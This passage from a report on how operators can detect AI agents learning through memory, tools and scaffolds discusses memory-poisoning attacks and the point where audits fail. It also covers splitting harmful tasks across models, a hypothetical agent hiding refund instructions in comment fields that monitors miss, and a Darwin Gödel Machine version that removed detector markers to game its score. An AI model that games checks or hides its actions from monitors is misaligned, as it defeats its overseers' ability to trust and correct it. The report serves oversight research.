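Every agent could search about 700 policy documents, so the gains are in addition to any benefit from ordinary document search. With corrections, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as without memory. It also solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never solved, compared with 5 when it received only verdicts. The timing suggests that the store caused the gains. In the first round, the agent that received corrections solved 9 tasks and the agent without memory solved 6. In later rounds, the agent with corrections solved 18, 16 and 23, while the other agent's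 results stayed roughly the same.

The store may only be caching answers, since the agent sees the right answer after failing and then faces the same task again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer talks differently each time, and that the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also gave each model the other's store. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude's store, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's.

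These results show that the rules still work when the wording or even the model changes. They don't show that the agent got better at banking in general, and one detail suggests that it didn't. By the time the agent first attempted the later tasks, the store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet first-attempt success was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task in the benchmark depends mostly on its own rule. On this evidence, the agents learned many narrow procedures, so an inspector should be slow to infer a broad skill from a large number of entries.

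A rule that works on one attempt can fail on the next. Mistral Large repeated a success on the next attempt only 65% of the time when given corrections, compared with 88% when given verdicts alone, though it had fewer successes to repeat with verdicts alone. Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct, whereas real customers' feedback would sometimes be wrong.

Learning is harder to monitor when agents exchange stores. An agent that receives a copy of another agent's store performs better from its first attempt, though it still fails at many tasks. Its run logs show no gradual improvement, and they don't include the attempts and corrections from which the other agent learned the rules. That evidence is in the logs of the agent that built the store, and that agent may belong to another company.

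### What different models save

When an agent writes a note, it is predicting what a later session will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports experiments on how well Claude models do this. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), describes one in which several models played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. Over 10,000 steps it wrote 413 files, many of which soon went out of date, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 saved only strategies, plans and rules it had tested, kept nine files and won four badges. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) says Fable 5 kept ten files.

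The number of files a system keeps is a poor measure of its skill, since ranking Fable 5 and Sonnet 3.7 by the size of their stores would put them in the wrong order. The comparison does not show that keeping fewer files helps, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have outplayed Sonnet 3.7 even without notes.

Models also differ in the kind of statements they save. 杨 reports that in a test with questions about a database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded unchecked guesses, while Claude Opus 5 recorded rules it had verified, earlier answers and warnings about traps. This difference affects how strong a note is as evidence. In the earlier made-up example, a confident note had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 because the agent often wrote one after a lucky success. If a more careful model did so only 10% of the time, and the other figure stayed the same, the same note would have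 a ratio of 9.

Instructions also matter. According to Lorica, more explicit instructions raised an older model's score in one of the experiments from 0.364 to 0.641, but 杨 reports that requiring models to record only their failures reduced the benefit of memory. A store may therefore suddenly begin to fill with well-tested rules because of a new model or prompt, and the operator should rule these out before concluding that the agent has learned more from its work.

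### What a store keeps, and what consolidation removes

At best, a memory store can show an operator what an agent has saved and how it has changed. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps memory as files, which the agent reads and edits with ordinary commands. jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on Anthropic's 2026 workshop about the service, adds that every edit creates a new version and that people can inspect the versions and edit the files themselves.

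If the billing agent used such a system, the operator could check things that the text of the five-line note alone would not show. The operator could compare the note with the previous version and see when the agent added it. If the entry also included the ID of the session that produced it, the operator could open that session's run log and check whether the refund went through. The operator could also run the agent on the same new complaints twice, once with the store as it was before the edit and once with the store as it was after.

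Many systems later reorganise what agents have written. Anthropic calls its version dreaming, in which a model rereads old transcripts between sessions, corrects notes, and combines them into more useful forms. In the Pokémon experiment, for example, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building and so kept falling into the same trap. The dreaming process corrected the note after comparing it with the original logs, and Claude then got through.

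Consolidation can also improve performance. One output is a wiki, a set of linked pages on particular topics. A Korean summary of the research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports a test in which Opus 5 answered 25 questions about company documents. The model met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and a search tool, and 53% with the search tool alone. On another task, where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki made no clear difference.

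However, consolidation can separate an entry from the evidence for it. According to jc-aiwiki, one dreaming job can process up to about 100 transcripts. A list of those transcripts would show where a new rule might have come from, but not which of them supported it. The memory system that Tablan and colleagues use merges repeated lessons into existing entries, removes entries that have decayed, and derives new ones from clusters of related lessons. No agent wrote the derived entries, and possibly none has tested them.

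For example, suppose the billing agent has one note to close the old invoice first when a customer changes plans, and another to do the same when a customer moves house. Consolidation might turn these into a rule for any account change. The new rule could be correct, but it describes a broader skill than either session demonstrated. Its timestamp records when the system merged the notes, which may be weeks after the two successes behind them.

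Stored memory can also lose details. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes the summary that replaces older messages in a long session as a "lossy boundary". Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which this kind of summarising lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some constraints on behaviour. Agents that share a store can also overwrite each other's work. Lorica describes a contract-analysis task in which several agents updated one table at the same time, and only 41 of 57 required facts survived. A rebuilt store, with one page per contract and the terms quoted word for word, captured all 57.

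Keeping the old versions and attaching source identifiers to each entry would prevent most of this loss, as long as the source runs are still available. Outsiders often can't get those runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that the code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

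### Entries that do nothing

A stored procedure can be correct and well documented but never affect the agent's work, because the agent may not retrieve it. In one framework that Lorica describes, tested on the Continual-ARC benchmark, the agent received the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. A file does not normally record when an agent reads it, so the operator needs a log of retrievals to see which entries the agent uses. A utility score like the one in *Memento-Skills* also helps, because a skill that the agent never uses has no successes or failures to count.

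In other cases the learning mechanism itself fails without any obvious sign. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a companion chatbot they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita was supposed to notice patterns in each person's behaviour. Each new observation started with a confidence of 0.3. If it matched an earlier one, the system was meant to raise the earlier entry's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate.

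Two of Lita's three layers of long-term memory never carried out the step that was supposed to build up knowledge. The matching test divided sentences into words at the spaces, but the Japanese entries had no spaces. The store of behaviour patterns also discarded 73.6% of its observations. Users still gave Lita's recall of past conversations an average rating of about 67%. The layer that stored individual facts did work, and Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that users credited the rest of the memory with what this layer did.

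Users could list what Lita currently remembered about them, but the list would not have revealed the fault, since plausible observations look much the same whether or not the system is building on them. The fault was visible in the write logs, where no entry's confidence had ever risen. Lita is a single small deployment, and the bug depends on the language, but it would be worth checking whether the update step has ever run in any system designed to learn.

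A memory store can also make an agent worse. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. An operator who took the growing store as evidence of growing ability would have been wrong.

### Tracing behaviour back to an entry

Removing entries and seeing what changes can show which ones matter, as Cloos and colleagues did with their agents' notes on the simulated island. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a systematic audit for harmful entries that an attacker has planted in an agent's memory through ordinary conversations.

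The audit starts when someone notices a harmful output, y*, in response to a request, q*. For each entry m that the agent retrieved, the auditor removes m from the store M and runs the request again. The entry's influence is

influence(m) = h(q*, y*) − h(q*, y without m)

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. If the harm disappears without the entry, its influence is 1. If nothing changes, its influence is 0.

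The audit also gives every entry in the store an anomaly score. A language model for comparing sentences checks whether the entry contradicts others on similar subjects, and a contradiction counts for more the more similar the subjects are. The final score is 0.6 times the rescaled influence plus 0.4 times the rescaled anomaly score. The auditor deletes the entries with the highest final scores.

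Tan and colleagues tested this on two attacks. In one, planted entries led the agent to give the wrong letter on multiple-choice questions that mentioned food. In the other, they led a shopping agent to buy a particular product whenever a customer wanted a toothbrush. Across the six combinations of three models and two attacks, the attacks succeeded 50% to 83% of the time before the audit. Afterwards, they succeeded 10% of the time in one combination, DeepSeek on the food questions, and never in the other five. Deleting the same number of entries at random made little difference.

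Both scores were necessary. For GPT-4o on the food questions, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 32% with the influence score alone, to 46% with the anomaly score alone, and to zero with both. The result depends on how the audit weights them. The attack succeeded 34% of the time when influence had a weight of 0.4, and 29% when it had a weight of 0.8. It is unclear how an auditor would choose the right weight for a different store. The published error rates cover only attacks that survive the audit, not harmless entries it removes by mistake. The figures are also not entirely consistent, since a second test of DeepSeek with the same proportion of planted entries gives 0%, while the main test gives 10%.

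The audit stops working when too many of the stored entries are planted. In the tests above, planted entries made up 20% of the store for the food questions and 15% for shopping. When their share was 25% for the food questions, the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the audit. When it was 24% for shopping, the attack succeeded 80% to 87% of the time, so the audit had no effect.

Tan and colleagues explain that the planted entries begin to support one another. If two notes contain the same procedure, removing either one doesn't change the behaviour because the other remains. Each note then has an influence of 0, even though together they cause the behaviour. Entries that agree with each other also look less anomalous.

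In the opposite case, two entries matter only in combination. This is hard to catch by reading the entries but easier to catch by removing them one at a time. Suppose the billing agent has one note that the refund tool approves credits under $50 without review, and another that the tool treats each old invoice as a separate claim. Both are ordinary facts about the software, and a reviewer who read them one at a time would probably approve them. But an agent with both notes could pay out $500 in unreviewed credits of less than $50 each. Removing either note would stop this, so each would have an influence of 1.

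To find notes that duplicate each other, the auditor has to remove entries in groups. If the agent retrieved five entries, there are 31 possible groups, including single entries, and if it retrieved 20, there are more than a million.

The same method could measure a skill if h recorded success instead of harm. But the audit requires a known event to replay, the store as it was at the time, and ideally a log of what the agent retrieved. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't help with undetected failures. Nobody would have a reason to audit a new skill that causes no trouble, either.

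### Text, vectors and weights

Everything so far assumes that the stored memory is text. Other forms leave different traces.

| Form of memory | Can people read it? | Does the main model's file change? | Can someone remove one item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and skill files | Yes | No | Yes, by deleting the entry |
| Text with a vector index for searching | Yes, if the system keeps the text | No | Yes |
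| Stored internal states | No | No | Difficult, if the system blends them |
| A separate memory model | No | No, but the memory model's file does | Difficult |
| Updated weights | No | Yes | Usually difficult |

The easiest way to check whether a model has changed is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. If the hash of a model's weights no longer matches the one from its release, the weights are different. The hash doesn't show what changed, and converting the weights to a smaller number format also changes the hash.

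Anyone can read a text note, but adding one doesn't change the model's hash or version number. An operator who records only the model version won't detect that a billing system has stored a hundred new procedures. Hashing the stored memory too would reveal that it had changed, but an active agent's memory changes in almost every session, so someone would still have to read what changed.

Stored internal states are worse for an operator on both counts. In *Metis*, a system of this kind, a trained component scores the activations at each token and keeps the most important ones. The system converts these into keys and values and adds them to a memory matrix, while reducing the weight of the matrix's earlier contents. The trained components stay fixed during use, so the model's hash doesn't change. The new information is in the matrix, which nobody can read directly and which has no separate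 entries. If each update reduced the old contents by a tenth, a lesson would have about 35% of its original strength after ten more updates, and it would be mixed with everything added later. An operator could save copies of the matrix and compare the system's performance with each. Rebuilding a lost copy would require every input since the start, in the right order.

*MeMo* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, training a separate memory model to supply new knowledge to a language model. The language model itself stays the same, so an operator has to track the hashes of both models.

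A November 2026 experiment shows that changing a model's weights may have little effect on its ordinary behaviour. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 write new abilities directly into two small open models. The agent designed new attention heads and MLP neurons, calculated their weights without training, and inserted them into the existing layers. One set of 100 heads and 6,252 neurons let a 1.5-billion-parameter model multiply 20-digit numbers, although the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits while building the set. With the new components, both models solved every sealed test problem at the longer lengths, while models given ordinary fine-tuning on a similar budget solved at most 2.1%.

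Each addition has a gate, a calculation that gives exactly zero unless the input resembles the intended task. On about a million tokens of unrelated text, models with six such additions gave exactly the same next-token probabilities as the originals. An operator who compared the old and new models on general text would have found no difference. In 54 of the 55 official sessions, the agent also left all the original weights unchanged. A check limited to those weights would usually have found nothing, but the hash of the complete file would have changed.

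These additions are less opaque than most changes to weights, because the agent built them with programs that it saved. An independent audit traced every added weight to the code that produced it, and other machines rebuilt 45 of the additions with identical hashes. Without those records, an inspector would have had to work out the purpose of thousands of new neurons. The agent had help that most deployed systems lack. People specified the tasks, and for some tasks the agent's manual described designs that had already worked. Because a separate agent made the additions, the experiment does not show a model learning from its own use.

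Developers still have reasons to move away from text. *Memory · Agents* summarises a paper's argument that an agent relying on retrieval can't apply an abstract rule to a case unlike anything in its store, whereas a rule in the weights can apply more widely. The first-attempt results from the simulated bank are consistent with this, though they could also reflect the lack of shared rules between tasks. Developers who want agents that generalise better from experience may have to accept memory that is harder to inspect.

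In *Loss of Oversight*, a report the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat memory as one of five sources of evidence about what AI systems are doing. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. They note that current systems store memories as text, which helps people oversee the systems, and warn that future systems may store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions.

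The report rates threats to oversight by likelihood and severity. In a summary, Taylor defines "likely" as a 55% to 75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. Severity measures damage to oversight rather than the harm an AI system might do, and has four levels, from low to extremely high. At the top level, the problem would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. Changes to memory and learning are one of six areas the summary lists as the most likely and most severe threats. All the ratings are judgements, and the experts disagreed on several underlying questions, including whether systems that reason without text will become dominant.

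Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep memory in text where they can, and keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on. For example, if a supplier replaced a text store with a vector memory in a routine update, the billing company might notice only that its agent had become better at remembering customers, and not discover that staff could no longer read the notes until someone tried to open the file.

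## Skills gained from tools, retrieved documents and scaffolds

The billing agent wrote its own notes, but a deployed system can also gain ability from things it did not write, such as an updated manual, a newly connected tool or a change in the software that runs the model. Zhou and colleagues compare such additions to a shopping list, which replaces the problem of remembering with the easier one of reading, without improving anyone's memory. Similarly, a system can start completing tasks it used to fail even though the model's own abilities have not changed.

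*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, has a definition that helps to locate these changes. It treats an agent as a pair (m, h), where m is the model and h is the harness, or scaffold, made up of three procedures:

h = (C, U, T)

C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model receives, so a retrieved document reaches the model through C. U carries out the model's actions and updates the state, so a new tool changes U. T determines when the run ends, so a rule that allows more attempts changes T.

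### Retrieved documents

When an agent searches a document collection or the web, the scaffold sends a query and adds the text it receives to the context window. If that text contains a procedure the model had not learned, the system can do something new for as long as the text is available.

Researchers have tested whether language models can learn to translate from supplied documents, using Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave models material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. The models could translate to some extent, but not as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate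 a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, found that almost all the benefit came from the translated examples and very little from the explanations of grammar. A record that an agent opened a grammar book would therefore not establish that it had learned any grammar.

Retrieval leaves a search query, the returned text, a longer prompt and, if the documents are on another machine, a network request. These traces appear only when the agent uses the document. Suppose staff at the internet provider add a page about mid-month plan changes to the manual. The system can now settle complaints about those changes, but its logs won't show this until a customer makes one. Adding the page doesn't change the model's hash, the scaffold's version or the agent's notes.

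If the log records only the page's address, the operator can't tell that the text has changed. Saving the retrieved text, or a hash of it, would reveal the change. The operator could also test whether the agent still succeeds with Monday's version of the manual. Access to the right document is by itself weak evidence that an agent can do a task. In the simulated bank, for example, agents that could search all the policy documents still failed most of their tasks.

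### Tools

A tool is a program that the model can call by writing its name and inputs in a set format. The scaffold runs the program and returns the result. The coding agent in Rivadeneira Quintero's experiment inserted thousands of neurons into a small model to make it multiply 20-digit numbers. An engineer can give a system the same ability by connecting a calculator, which adds a few lines to the configuration and a short description to the context window. Pacchiardi and colleagues would call the calculator an affordance rather than a capability, but the system can now answer questions it used to get wrong.

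Adding a tool usually leaves good evidence. The system's configuration changes, the tool's name appears in the run log, and using a tool on another company's server creates network requests. But if that company improves its tool without changing the name, the system gains an ability while its configuration stays the same.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to its ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) includes a comparison from the software company Vercel, whose engineers cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%.

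### Code that the agent writes

An agent that can run code can make its own tools, though it may not keep them. In *Phronix*, Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to install a tracer, a program that records how other software reads and writes data, and add it to a genetics workflow. The agent tried three ways of installing it before one worked, and diagnosed a missing build setting in the process. It made 49 of its 50 tool calls to the shell, an ordinary tool for running typed commands. The agent saved no script or notes, and the harness discarded the transcript at the end of the session, so a second run would have had to start from scratch.

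Devarajan and colleagues' system records each run and saves what worked as tools and instructions. For example, the same build setting was missing every time on one computer, so the system saved the fix as a program. Choosing which functions to trace takes judgement, so it saved instructions for that in a skill file. Before a new tool enters the store, a checker compiles it and rejects it if it duplicates an existing one.

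On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the share of tasks solved by two cheaper models rose from 29% and 27% to 91% and 87%. When the store was already filled, a run used less than a third of the tokens of one ordinary attempt. Some of the gain probably comes from reuse on recurring tasks, and some from extra attempts, which the system allows as long as a failing task's results keep improving. The figures therefore don't show that the models could solve this many unfamiliar bugs on the first try.

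At first, the system created about 8 to 31 stored items per task, but it created fewer than two once it had what the task needed. An operator who looked only for new files would therefore see the least activity when the system was most capable.

A list of tool names can also stop being informative. Descriptions of about 1,150 learned tools filled roughly 95,000 tokens of the context window, so once there are more than 64 tools, the system shows the model only two dispatchers, through which it reaches all the others. An agent with 100 learned tools would show the same two names as an agent with 1,000, and the operator would have to read the inputs to the dispatchers or inspect the store to tell them apart.

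Agents can also rewrite their own scaffolds. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents the best-known early example, in which a coding agent with a frozen model edited its own scaffold's code. The system tested each new version on programming tasks and archived those that still worked, and later rounds could start from any archived version. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first. Its improvements included better file-editing tools and a step that generated several solutions and chose among them.

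The archive recorded each version's parent, so a reader could trace the edits that led to the gain. But an agent that can edit its scaffold may also be able to edit the parts that produce this evidence. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to stop falsely reporting that it had used tools. One version got a high score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on.

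### More attempts and more computation

A scaffold can raise a system's success rate without supplying any information about the task. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, each attempt is independent of the others, and a reliable checker recognises a correct answer. All ten attempts fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

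The system has learned nothing, since its first attempt at the next problem still has a 10% chance of success. The repeated attempts are visible in its token use. If it stops at its first success, it makes about 6.5 attempts per problem on average, so it uses about 6.5 times as many tokens as a system that tries once.

The number of attempts per solved problem does not change, however. With single attempts, the system solves one problem in ten, so it makes ten attempts per solution. With retries, it averages 6.5 attempts per problem and solves 65% of problems, which is also ten attempts per solution. If the system had become better at the problems, it would need fewer attempts per solution. This measure is therefore better than the total number of attempts for telling retries from learning, provided that the mix of problems stays the same.

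The 65% figure depends on both assumptions. If the agent always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest, its average is also 10%, but making ten attempts doesn't raise it. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the system gives a correct answer about 55% of the time and a wrong one about 25% of the time. In the remaining 20% or so of cases, the checker rejects all ten attempts.

A scaffold can also divide a job among sub-agents, which are additional runs of a model, each with its own context window. The system can then process more text than one window can hold, and the additional runs also show up as extra model calls and spending. If the sub-agents pass on what they find, or a retry includes the record of the failed attempt, later attempts are no longer independent and some in-context learning may occur.

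High token use can also be a sign of failure. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, found that the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run by the same model in the same scaffold. A rise in token use may come from a new retry rule, a new way of dividing up the work, or an agent that is stuck.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

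ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning, and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the games, tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with that baseline, so the score measures how efficiently the model learns each game.

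*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one. The gap was larger for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

The setups differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write visible notes about anything it wants to keep. The adapted setup uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a breakdown for an earlier version of the model, at different settings for how much it reasons:

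| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapted cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapted setup performed better and cost less at every setting. An operator who expected a more capable system to cost more, as in the retry example, would have missed the change.

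OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why costs can fall. In July, OpenAI examined attempts by an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about one sixth as many output tokens.

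Neither setting contains any information about the games, so most of the gap probably comes from in-context learning that the standard setup interrupts. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize told OpenAI its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but someone who wants to know what a deployed system can do needs its score in the scaffold it runs in. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

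The adapted setup, which produced the higher scores, also leaves outsiders less to read. In the standard setup, Astra's notes included entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a planned series of changes to two coloured mechanisms in a puzzle. A person who knows the game can follow these terse notes. In the adapted setup, much of what the model has worked out is in the preserved reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot see.

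ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote maze_solver.py. It then wrote combat_solver.py, once it had found the rules for fighting, and patrol_solver.py, for guards that move. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Programs like these are unusually strong evidence of learning because an inspector can run them on a new position and check whether their rules are right.

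An entry in ARC Prize's 2026 competition worked in a similar way with an open model and no internet connection. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The best submission scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. One submission also switched after six hours to weights with additional training, none of it on the test games. An observer who saw better results after that point might have attributed them to the agent's growing files, although the weights had also changed.

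### How much the scaffold adds

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such gains on a common scale. They reviewed what they called post-training enhancements, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. For each one, they estimated how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. The estimate was more than five times as much for most of the methods, and more than 20 times for some. They based these estimates on other researchers' results with models that are now old.

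More recent studies hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* also fixes the tasks, the context window, the time limit, the random seeds and the software that serves the model, to make the comparison fair. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on software-bug tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test with simulated customers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compared a scaffold built for software work with a general one.

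| Model | Source | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 34% | 68% |
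| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 12% | 46% |

The τ-bench figures come from 15 tasks, so GPT-4o's highest and lowest scores differ by four tasks. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a larger comparison by Starace, who registered the plan in advance and ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA. The choice of scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 percentage points.

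*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, found that scaffolds made little difference. Across 642 programming tasks, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds only 0.3%. The variance of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.25, so the scaffolds' share is at most 0.00075. The square root of this is about 0.027, so the scaffolds' success rates typically lay within about 3 percentage points of their average. By the same measure, the gap between 34% and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would account for about 12% of the variance.

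The most likely explanation is the choice of scaffolds. Those in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were all suited to programming, but the leaderboard's general scaffold was not designed for it. A scaffold may have a large effect when it lacks something the task requires, but a small one once it has the essentials. The number of tokens used can still vary widely. Kimi K3, one of the models tested, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all of them.

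A system can also gain a skill while its average score stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. If a billing agent starts settling double payments but can no longer handle address changes, its success rate may stay at 60%. An operator would need results for each type of task to notice either change.

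An agent's score may also rise without any gain in ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds gave the agent worked examples that overlapped with the airline customer-service test questions. An agent with that scaffold could score higher because it had already seen some of the answers.

### Where the evidence breaks down

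The model's developer often does not run the scaffold. A customer may have written it, and the documents, tools and retry rules may be on the customer's computers. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 5 in its scaffold, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. The two scores may come from different sets of games. Still, Anthropic could not have learned what Opus 5 can do in that scaffold by testing the model only in Anthropic's own scaffold. In ordinary use, ten retries might look to the developer like ten unrelated requests, and the developer would receive a tool's description but not its code.

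A customer can also divide a job among models from several companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, broke harmful tasks into parts. A strong model with good safeguards did the difficult but harmless-looking parts, and a weaker model with poor safeguards did the rest. Together they completed tasks that neither could reliably complete alone. Testing the models separately would not have revealed this ability, and each company would have had records of only its own model's part.

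Even an operator who controls the whole system can miss a new use of an ordinary tool. Suppose the internet provider's account software has a comment field for staff, and the billing agent discovers that later sessions read these comments whenever they open the account. The agent starts leaving refund instructions in the field. The tool list and the notes folder stay the same, network requests go to the usual server, and spending hardly changes, so the only evidence is the text of the comments.

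The shell makes this problem worse because one tool can do almost anything. In the tracer installation that Devarajan and colleagues describe, a monitor that checked only tool names would have recorded the same familiar name 49 times. To learn that the agent had diagnosed a missing build setting, someone would have had to read the commands and their results before the harness discarded them.

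## What run logs record, and who can read them

A run log could have kept the text of the commands and results from the tracer installation, but only if someone had set it up to do so. The most widely shared format for these logs leaves that text out by default.

### The parts of a run log

One request from a user can set off dozens of model calls and tool calls, so a log needs to show how they fit together as well as what each one did. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, has one for this. The format's basic unit is the span, an entry for one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. Spans can contain other spans. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one span covers an agent's whole response to a question and contains a span for each call to the model and each tool the agent runs. Engineers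 call the full set of nested spans a trace, which is a narrower sense of the word than in this report's title.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields that software should fill in.

| Field | On by default? |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, such as a model call or a tool call | Yes |
| Model's name and the company that provides it | Yes |
| Start time and duration | Yes |
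| Number of input and output tokens | Yes |
| Identifier for the session | Yes, if the software has one available |
| Tool's name and an identifier for the call | Yes |
| Type of error | Yes, if the operation fails |
| Instructions, prompts and model outputs | No |
| Full definitions of the available tools | No |
| Arguments sent to a tool, and its result | No |
| Search queries and the list of retrieved documents | No |

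The conventions leave out the content by default because it is often large and sensitive. Storing it costs money, privacy law may restrict it, and the engineers who check whether a service is running may have no legitimate reason to read customers' messages. A company can choose to log the content. For busy systems, the conventions recommend keeping the text in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the log. A full record then depends on both stores, and if the text is deleted before the log entry, the log will point to text that no longer exists.

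Run logs don't capture everything even when content recording is turned on. The entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, not the document's text. The software may also shorten long messages.

The log format is still changing. The OpenTelemetry project moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Recording content remained optional after the move, and the newer conventions include operations for reading and writing memory.

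Software also doesn't produce logs in a given format until someone builds in support for it. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) notes that adding this support for each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and describes a trial in which AI agents do much of the work. The popular coding assistants VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code can already export records in the OpenTelemetry format. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also began letting developers export records of the agents they build on its platform.

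### The billing agent's log, before and after

The invented log below covers the session in which the billing agent worked out its refund procedure. The first two columns are recorded by default, and the last two only if the company has turned on content recording. The log omits the model calls between the tool calls.

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
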